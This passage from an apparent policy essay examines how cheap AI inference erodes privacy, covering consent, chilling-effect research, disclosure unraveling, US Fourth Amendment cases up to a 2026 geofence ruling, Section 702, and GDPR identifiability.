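Consent is informed only if the person knows roughly what a disclosure will reveal. Pruitt could have read exactly what the supermarket would record about her, but what those records would reveal also depended on records from her gym, her forum and the county, and on models that nobody had built yet. If 20 organisations hold records about her, there are 190 ways to combine the records of two organisations and 1,048,555 ways to combine those of two or more, so no consent form could explain what each combination would reveal.

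Some records reveal nothing until somebody combines them with others. *A Proposal for Amending Privacy Regulations to Tackle the Challenges* (Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Kempa-Liehr, 2021) gives a mathematical example with two databases. One holds a demographic score, A, that gives some indication of how a person will vote. The other holds a score, B, for how the person uses a social media site. B alone doesn't help predict votes, because people with any given score split about evenly. But in the model, a person can hold either of two stable opinions when the absolute value of A is at most 2(B/3)^1.5. Someone with an A of 1 has a settled opinion if B is 0.75 but could hold either opinion if B is 3. An analyst with both databases can therefore identify the people whose votes would be easiest to change. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often real data behaves like this.

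Erdélyi and colleagues compare this with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that paid roughly 300,000 people to fill in a personality survey before the 2016 American election. The stated purpose was research, and the answers by themselves were anonymous. The company wanted the answers to train a model that could infer anyone's personality from Facebook data. This probably did not change many votes, but few people filling in the survey could have guessed what it was for.

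People are also bad at spotting what a single remark reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short comments, each of which let an LLM infer one of eight attributes, such as age or location. Participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying the attribute. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. This worked for 28 per cent of the rewrites, and ChatGPT had a higher success rate. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach, while making details vaguer or more ambiguous worked more often. The comments were artificial, and people might try harder when they have a real secret to protect. But they could also do worse outside the study, because nearly three quarters of the participants had at least a four-year degree and people don't normally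 get told which attribute to hide.

Consent may still work for uses of data, because people can foresee uses better than inferences. Pruitt has no idea what buying ginger sweets reveals about her, but she knows she doesn't want her shopping to affect her life insurance. Even then, she would have to trust everyone who later obtained the data to respect her choice. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, criticises treating privacy as a matter of individual choice, "as though we are all islands".

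### Saying and reading less

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen to do it. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one on Wikipedia after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. He tracked the readership of 48 articles over 32 months, choosing subjects from a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "car bomb" and "jihad". Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards, a drop of 19.0 per cent, though Penney reports it as about 19.5.

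Readership might have been falling anyway, so he also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures. He left out the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its readership in two of the months. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by just under 25 per cent in June 2013. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

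Part of that drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. Penney subtracts this, which leaves about 10 points to explain. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent, but views of articles on security agencies also fell, by 19 per cent once he had removed two outliers. When he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the drop for the agencies disappeared and the drop for the terrorism articles remained. Views of articles on infrastructure barely changed.

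Penney's analysis later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and the Justice Department asked a statistician to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that readership peaked in April 2013 and was already falling in May, before the disclosures. He mentions the Boston Marathon bombing as one possible reason for the peak. He also argues that adding up the readership of 48 very different articles exaggerates the statistical significance, and that data up to 2018 shows no long-term decline. Salzberg was working for the government, but anyone can check the timing on a graph, and it weakens Penney's case. Penney's study still gives some evidence that readers briefly avoided sensitive subjects, but much less evidence of a lasting change, and he acknowledges that his data ended in August 2014.

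Experiments can deal with the timing problem because researchers decide who hears about surveillance and when. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news items over six weeks. For each item, they randomly chose whether a participant got a version that drew attention to data collection. For example, one version of an item covered abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

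After reading items about data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13 per cent, so if 60 people in 100 had been comfortable searching, about 57 still would be. The odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23 per cent. These effects are small but fairly convincing. However, the items raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a similar scale, so some of the discomfort may have come from the alarming stories rather than from surveillance itself. People who happened to receive more surveillance items overall were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information.

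The stakes are higher in a dictatorship. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded some of them that the government might be able to see their online activity. The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" on sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points, but had no effect on a harmless question about working hours (Karpa, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*). The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else, so the reminder mostly deterred the better informed from answering. Telling people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference, perhaps because they didn't believe it.

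Other studies have found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues list two. In one, a German law against online hate speech led to slightly more deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. In the other, teaching Austrian students about data collection did not change their behaviour.

All this research concerns people who think someone may be watching, which is not quite the same as knowing what a model can infer. A reader who fears the NSA can avoid an article on car bombs, but a gardener who hears that a question about gloves might reveal cancer doesn't know what to avoid, so she may carry on as before or stop posting. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *Chilling Effects*, count uncertainty among the main causes of self-censorship in the United States today, along with surveillance, personal threats and abuse of power. The fear has real grounds, since *Stop the Chill* (2026), by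 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes government agencies using AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. According to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects* (2026), Penney now argues that the fear of a permanent digital profile affects how people live in general. That is plausible, but a six-week experiment can't test it.

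### Worried people who keep talking

Chatbots seem to encourage people to disclose more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most took no steps to protect themselves. A few only typed because they thought they would accidentally reveal more if they spoke.

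Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted the conversations would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent their finances. On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

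People can consider information private and still disclose it without being inconsistent, though researchers often describe this as a gap between what people say and what they do. Patients consider their symptoms sensitive but describe them to a doctor because they want help and expect the doctor to keep them confidential. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump may likewise object only to what happens to the conversation afterwards. Some people also disclose information because they need the service. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) describe being online as both a need and a norm, which makes it hard to withdraw. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health despite fearing surveillance or prosecution. Many did not know, or misunderstood, what the companies did with their data.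 There is no evidence that the popular chatbots report users to the police unprompted, but the police can demand the records.

Tran and colleagues also tested what people find acceptable. Each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, with seven details varying at random. People were more accepting if they had consented, the data was anonymous, or personal details had been removed. Acceptance did not detectably differ between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes. Under contextual integrity, both recipient and purpose should matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing regardless of who receives the data, or may draw distinctions that the scenarios missed. Either way, the participants trusted consent and anonymity, the two safeguards that inference and re-identification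 weaken most.

### When silence counts against you

People also disclose because others do. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies an economic argument called unraveling to personal data. Suppose five applicants for life insurance are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to the insurer. Each can prove her value for free, for example with a medical record. The insurer can't tell the silent applicants apart, so it values each of them at the average for that group.

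| Round | Still silent | How the insurer values silence | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 |
| 2 | 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 40, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

The last applicant discloses nothing, but the insurer now knows her value too. Nobody forced anyone to disclose, and each applicant who did gained by it at the time. Peppet writes in the abstract, quoted in PogoWasRight's *Unraveling Privacy*, that disclosure turns from a consensual decision into "a more coerced" one. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, people who keep secrets then look as if they have "something to hide". Peppet applies the argument to fitness trackers in a blog post that PogoWasRight quotes. He considers them a threat to privacy even if nobody hacks them and their makers never share the data underhandedly.

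Unraveling can stop early if proof is expensive. If it costs 25, the applicant worth 100 still discloses, and then so does the one worth 80. The applicant worth 60 would be left with 35 after paying for proof but gets 40 by staying silent, so she and the remaining two don't disclose. The argument also fails if applicants can lie about their value or don't know it, if the insurer doesn't notice who is silent, or if people have many innocent reasons for silence, such as not owning a tracker. And if the law stops the insurer from using health data, nobody has a reason to produce a clean record.

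Cheap inference removes some of these obstacles. Software can assemble the proof for almost nothing, and the insurer can use a model to estimate each silent applicant's value instead of using the average. If the model rates the applicant worth 60 at only 50, she gains 10 by proving her true value, whatever the other applicants do. If it rates the applicant worth 40 at 45, she has a reason to stay silent. But the insurer can infer that applicants it underrates will disclose, so it should suspect that it has overrated the silent ones and lower its estimates. Once the second applicant's rating falls below 40, she also gains by disclosing.

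If the model becomes accurate enough, the insurer no longer needs anyone to disclose, and withdrawing helps only by making the insurer's estimate less precise. Pruitt could delete her forum account, but an insurer might treat a missing online history as a bad sign. People who withdraw to avoid surveillance may therefore face the same penalty as people with something to hide.

### Changes in particular settings

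Some institutions have changed what they publish or how easily people can search it, although they made many of these changes in response to search engines and bulk copying rather than LLMs.

In June 2025, Reddit began to let users hide some or all of their posts from their profiles. The posts remain visible in the forums where users wrote them, so the change will deter a curious colleague more than a company with its own copy of the site. A person can also open a new account for each sensitive subject, which gives a matching system less text to work with, but she then loses the reputation and friends attached to the old account. Chatbot companies have also had to limit what others can find. Tran and colleagues mention the discovery in August 2025 that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some containing medical records. OpenAI withdrew the option that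 had let search engines find them.

Researchers who publish interviews usually promise to remove names, but AI agents have identified some interviewees anyway. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested whether participants could protect themselves. A chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive subject, and some could then edit their transcripts, alone or with AI help. Participants tended to overshare, and AI-aided editing reduced the personal details they disclosed without making the data less useful. This is a cheap improvement, but it mainly deals with identifying details that the software recognises. A scientist who deletes her university's name may still describe an experiment that only her laboratory has run. Archives can avoid this problem by letting only approved researchers read the full transcripts, but this makes the findings harder for anyone else to check.

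American courts have deliberately preserved some obscurity. Since 2007, federal rules have told people filing documents to give only the year of a birth date and the last four digits of a social security number. A year of birth, combined with a postcode and sex, singles out almost nobody, according to Golle's figures. The same rules let anyone read the full file of an immigration or social security case at the courthouse, but mostly limit online access to the parties. A reporter can still look up a particular case, but the files are hard to copy in bulk.

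Restrictions on property records have mainly protected people in public office. In 2020 a gunman who had found a federal judge's home address killed her son, Daniel Anderl, at the house. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites and data brokers stop disclosing their home addresses, and Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. Neither law would cover Pruitt or most women hiding from a violent ex-husband, though many states have separate programs that give abuse victims a substitute address.

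Journalists can do less to protect a source, because the people trying to identify the source often hold records that the newsroom never sees. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed the NSA a leaked report to authenticate it. Using two lists and no AI, the agency found that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. An employer with an LLM could also compare an anonymous quotation with years of staff emails. Encrypted contact with a reporter doesn't protect against this, since the clue is in the published words. A reporter can paraphrase the source and leave out telling details, but readers then have less reason to believe the story.

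### Moving the duty to the person who looks

All of these measures require the person who discloses, or the publisher, to guess what a later searcher might do. The alternative is to put a duty on the searcher. Rumbold and Wilson's theory already implies such a duty for people who deliberately infer private facts. There is also a good practical argument for it. An employer who has an agent investigate "heronwater" knows what he is looking for and why, whereas Pruitt would have to anticipate every searcher for the rest of her life.

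Medical confidentiality is one existing model for such a duty. It binds a small group of identifiable people who learn about an illness because the patient needs their help, and who can lose their jobs or licences for disclosing it. It works fairly well because breaches can often be traced, but it doesn't apply to a neighbour who guesses the illness from the patient's headscarf.

The taboo on outing gay people reaches further, applying to strangers as well as friends, and to people who worked the fact out for themselves as well as those who were told in confidence. It rests on the idea that people should choose when to come out and to whom. The taboo didn't help Oliver Sipple in court, and people have long argued about an exception for closeted politicians who vote against gay rights. But the taboo shows that a society can treat a fact as a person's own to reveal even when many others know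 it.

Both norms mainly forbid repeating a fact. Neither requires anyone to avoid thinking about it, so Mainz's objection to a duty not to infer does not apply to them. The table compares duties at each stage.

| Act | Existing norm | Chance of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Hospital staff should not open records of patients they aren't treating | Good where a system logs access, poor on the open web |
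| Inferring | Very few | Poor unless someone stores or publishes the result |
| Repeating | Medical confidentiality, the taboo on outing | Fairly good, because somebody hears it |
| Acting on it | Bans on discrimination | Moderate, through patterns in many decisions |

France has one of the few laws against inference itself. Since 2019 it has been a crime there, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict how they decide cases. The rulings stay public, and the law restricts only what readers may do with them. Such a rule can protect the wrong people, since citizens have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a judge treats similar defendants differently.

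Curiosity is a problem for any norm against searching. In *The Security Risks of Third-Party Data*, Schneier discussed hacked databases, including one from a site for people seeking affairs, and wrote that "of course people are going to look" for those they know. He added that they would often misread what they found, because an email address could be in such a database for many reasons. Most of these searches happen in private, where nobody can see them and disapprove. AI developers could make their agents refuse to name the owners of anonymous accounts, which would deter casual snoops, but a determined searcher could still run an open model.

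A norm against repeating the inference would do little to restrain an insurer, which can reject Pruitt without telling anyone why. She would need a rule that stops the insurer from acting on the inference and from rewarding applicants who volunteer their health records. If the insurer could reward disclosure, healthy applicants would disclose, and it could infer from Pruitt's silence that she is unhealthy. Such a rule is well suited to companies, because a regulator can examine their thousands of decisions for patterns.

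The norm suits individuals less well, partly because some private searches are justified. A woman may reasonably check whether a man she is about to meet has a history of violence. But if the norm allowed searches for safety, an abusive ex-husband could claim the same exception by saying he was worried about his former wife, and neither an agent nor a bystander could easily tell that he was lying.

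## Legal limits on government access in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures", but it binds only the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge a fair probability that the evidence is there and describe what they will search. These rules apply only if what the police do counts as a search, and most disputes about personal data are about whether it does.

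### Reasonable expectations and third parties

Courts once mainly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. That changed in 1967 with *Katz v. United States*. FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth and recorded a gambler's calls. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though the agents had not trespassed on his property. Under the test Justice Harlan proposed, which courts still use, the person must actually expect privacy and society must accept that expectation as reasonable.

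Justice Gorsuch complains that nobody knows whether the second part of the test depends on what people do expect or what they should expect. If it depends on what they do expect, people could lose their protection by reading about what AI can infer. The Court has partly avoided this problem by using the past as a baseline. In 2001, when it ruled that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search, it aimed to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

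Under the third-party doctrine, a large exception to the test, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to others. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court let investigators have a man's cheques and deposit slips because he had taken the risk that his bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. The doctrine would also cover Joan Pruitt's gym log and loyalty account. Police would need a subpoena, but not probable cause, to force the supermarket to hand over her purchase records.

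### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if none would alone. It entered Fourth Amendment law through the case of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner. Police suspected him of dealing drugs and tracked his Jeep by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that this was a search because, although anyone could have seen the Jeep on the road, no stranger would have watched every trip for a month. As an example, the court said that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

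In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. The mosaic theory survived in two concurring opinions, supported by five justices in total. Justice Alito based a constitutional argument on practical obscurity. He argued that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that the police would not do it. He set no exact limit but said that four weeks was too long. Justice Sotomayor thought that even short-term tracking could reveal too much, and suggested reconsidering the third-party doctrine.

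Under the mosaic theory, a series of lawful police steps becomes a search once there are enough of them. In a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr objected that courts could not apply the theory. They had always examined each police action separately, and no one can say how many steps are enough. Suppose an officer tracks Pruitt's phone to a cancer clinic. One visit could mean that she was driving a friend, while three visits at three-week intervals suggest chemotherapy. It is unclear whether the search starts at the third visit or whether the first two become searches as well, and whether the officer must also count her purchases or tracking by another police force. Kerr's objection is strong against the theory as a rule for police, who need to know in advance what they may do, but it does not show that aggregation is harmless.

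In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-tower records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that getting seven days of these records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements with "just the click of a button". He declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and people can hardly avoid creating them. The Court expressly left undecided whether getting fewer than seven days of records would also be a search.

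### Two hours of location data

The Court returned to that question in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Security cameras had filmed him apparently talking on a phone, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on every phone inside a boundary at a certain time. The company was Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search had three steps:

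1. Google gave police an hour of data, without names, on the 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of data on where they had been, both inside and outside the boundary.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area immediately afterwards. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because officers had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel held that there had been no search, and the full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question.

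Six of the nine justices held that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for herself, Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, while Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

Kagan relied heavily on how easy tracking has become. Location History let police see where people had been "with no real effort", without deciding in advance whom to watch. It was also more detailed than the records in *Carpenter*, averaging 720 readings a day instead of 101.

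The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police learn. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. Police could also easily get around a time limit. If they could take six hours of data freely, they might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

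The number of readings supports her view. A day of Location History contains 720 readings, slightly more than the 707 or so in a week of Carpenter's records, though two hours of it contains only about 60. A limit measured in days would therefore have let police obtain much more information as the technology improved.

Kagan also pointed out that the police had picked their two hours, with hindsight, from a record of everything. The short period was convenient for them and did not really limit their power. The Court kept the concern behind the mosaic theory, that cheap tracking can expose a whole life, but applied it to the database police can draw on instead of the amount they take from it. This settles Kerr's question for phone location data, because there is no threshold to reach. Courts must still decide which other kinds of data to treat the same way.

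The government also argued that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily, since only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on Location History and people could evidently live without it. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how closely it would track them. She added that because nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, people do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

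#### The other opinions

Gorsuch would have dropped the *Katz* test and treated the data as Chatrie's property. Google's terms described the data as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. On this view, he still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver who hands a valet the keys still owns the car. This argument would help Pruitt less against a data broker, since she has no agreement with the broker and may not know that it has a file on her.

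Alito, now in dissent, distinguished the case from the month of tracking in *Jones* because the police had asked for two hours of data, centred on a public place, that Chatrie had chosen to share. He thought the majority had abandoned the limits that made *Carpenter* narrow, and that police would now need a warrant for any phone location data held by a company, however short the period it covered. He also called the ruling advisory, because it would probably not help Chatrie and concerned an obsolete procedure (Google has since moved these records onto users' devices). Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and thought the Court was right to take the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had disclosed to Google.

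The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held it invalid for at least the second and third steps, because it set no criteria for choosing among the users. Jackson noted that officers first sought the extra data on all 19 people and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they settled on had travelled to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

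Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling, because the appeals court can again admit the evidence under the good-faith exception. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that it almost certainly will. The ruling matters more for other companies that still store customers' locations. The UNC School of Government cites Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them.

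### What the ruling leaves open

#### Data other than location

Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. The majority didn't say, and it left *Miller* in place. So police need a warrant to make a company reveal that Pruitt's phone was at the cancer clinic for two hours, but probably not to get her bank's record of a payment to the clinic that afternoon. Alito thought this difference made no sense and wanted less protection for location data, though someone who agrees that it makes no sense could equally want more protection for bank records.

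The mosaic theory might have helped Pruitt, because a court applying it could hold that her purchases, gym visits and payments together revealed so much that assembling them was a search. If courts instead ask only whether each type of data is protected, the government could build a revealing file entirely from unprotected types, without obtaining her phone's location history.

#### Buying instead of demanding

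The Supreme Court did not discuss purchases, and Just Security reports that agencies consider them exempt from the warrant requirement because they compel nobody.

There is a serious legal argument that the government may buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment limits what the government does, and a broker that sells willingly is not acting under government orders. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had not searched or seized anything, because he did only what any customer could do.

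Critics reply that the harm to Pruitt is the same whether an agency buys records of her movements or demands them. The comparison with the bookshop is also weak, because the shop owned its magazines and they revealed nothing about anyone outside the sale, whereas a broker sells information about people who have no say in it. And if an agency doesn't need a warrant for data it buys, it can avoid the rule in *Chatrie* whenever a broker has the data and the agency has enough money.

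Kagan's wording gives support to both the government and its critics on whether police can buy personal data. She wrote in her introduction that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, which favors the government, but in her conclusion she wrote that they do so when they "access" it, which would include buying it. Her main worry, that the government can look up everyone's movements, applies equally to data it buys. This makes the critics' case stronger than it was before June, at least for location data, but a court could still limit the ruling to its facts.

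The sale of such data could weaken the critics' case. In the heat-sensor ruling, the Court stressed that the device was "not in general public use", so a government lawyer could argue that people can't reasonably expect privacy in data that anyone may buy. That argument has the same flaw as the cost argument, since most people can't get the data that brokers sell.

#### Analysing records already held

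Even a ban on buying data would not stop an agency from using AI on records it had obtained lawfully. *Section 702*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already has. For example, an FBI agent investigating tax fraud can get the suspect's returns from the IRS. The explainer adds that the court overseeing foreign-intelligence surveillance has ruled four times that an FBI search of records the government already has is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

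Other judges have disagreed. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, that searching intercepted messages for a particular American needs its own justification. In a ruling released in January 2025, the trial judge then found that the FBI should have obtained a warrant. These cases concern the contents of private messages, which courts protect most strongly, so they would do little to protect Pruitt if an agency ran a model over her tax and benefit records and inferred that she was ill.

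### Rules for buying data and using AI on it

With the constitutional question unsettled, agencies mostly follow their own rules. In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a policy framework for commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" datasets, meaning those with a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data on activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Just Security criticises the framework for leaving each agency to interpret these terms and for not naming location data as sensitive. Agencies also choose their own safeguards from a list that includes restricting access, requiring written approval and deleting Americans' details.

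The pattern-of-life test is a mosaic threshold and has the weakness that Kerr identified. A list of phones at a cancer clinic on one afternoon doesn't establish anyone's pattern of life, but after *Chatrie* police would need a warrant to demand it. The framework's other test might cover the list, but only if an agency decided that the volume was substantial. In July 2026, Just Security still treated the framework as current, but noted that it doesn't address how LLMs could weaken the safeguards.

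The newest rules on AI come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced a memorandum by President Biden and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It also bars them from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires any use to respect the Constitution and the laws protecting citizens' privacy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil-liberties language as lip service. That language does make agency heads responsible for compliance. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new limit on buying or analysing data if the government considers both lawful, and nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum.

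The details were due by 3 September in a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, but it is unclear whether officials have issued it. A classified annex was due at the same time. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system the agencies rely on, which would make it harder for a supplier to enforce limits like those in Anthropic's contract.

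Congress has considered a firmer rule, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up, and it died when that Congress ended. In July 2026, Just Security described similar legislation, including the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, as still pending. Civil-liberties groups were still asking Congress to close the "data broker loophole" in mid-November. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

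### The fight over Section 702

Supporters of limits on data purchases have tried to attach them to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the intelligence agencies badly want renewed. Section 702 lets agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Instead, a special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. If Pruitt emailed one of them, the agencies could collect her message too, and the FBI could later search for it by her name without a warrant.

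Intelligence agencies say they could not easily do without Section 702 surveillance. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Supporters also say that the worst abuses are over. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) credits a 2024 law with more than 50 reforms. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose 34 per cent to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase.

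Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center, a legal institute, says the true number may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. She also objects that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of American companies the government can compel to help.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing court orders, which stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The last approval dates from March and runs out on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

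Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed in the spring, when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Some senior Democrats now want to renew the law before their party takes control of Congress in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that a Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The article quotes Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who warned that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil-liberties groups oppose renewing the law this way, and want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

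A warrant rule might also miss some searches that AI makes easy. One option the Congressional Research Service describes would require a warrant for searches that use "U.S. person terms", such as an American's name or email address. An analyst who asked a model to find likely protesters would use no such term, but could still get a list of Americans. To cover such searches, Congress would have to write a rule that applied to the results as well as the search terms.

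## Data protection law and the regulation of inferences

Data protection law covers companies as well as most public bodies, so it might stop a life insurer from working out that Joan Pruitt has cancer, which a warrant rule for the FBI would not. The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, to tell the people concerned, and often to show them the data or delete it on request. But these duties apply only if the data relates to an identifiable person.

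### Means reasonably likely to be used

EU courts and regulators decide whether a person is identifiable by asking what means the data holder, or somebody else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. They consider the time and money this would take with current technology. In effect, EU law applies the idea of practical obscurity by treating data as anonymous when identifying people in it would take unreasonable effort.

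The boundary of personal data therefore moves as identification gets easier. Suppose that in 2020 a university published interviews with nurses without their names, and a detective would have needed 15 hours to identify one of them. An AI agent can now try in minutes for about $4. The same transcripts may now be personal data, and the university can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

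Inexpensive attempts to identify people often fail, though. When Wen and Li ran an agent on Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, they got names for only 43 interviewees. The GDPR sets no percentage threshold, so a lawyer for the publisher could call 3.4 per cent a small risk, while a regulator could reply that 43 people is a lot.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the test in 2016, after the German politician Patrick Breyer sued over government websites that logged visitors' IP addresses. The government couldn't identify him from the address alone, but his internet provider could. The court held that the address was personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the provider's information, for example after a cyberattack. It added that a method is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or it takes disproportionate time, money and labour.

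The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that nearly all data would eventually meet this test, and that nobody could comply with such demanding duties for all of it. Cheap AI agents make her warning more pressing. But if data is left outside the law, nobody has to protect it from later, more capable agents.

### One file, two holders

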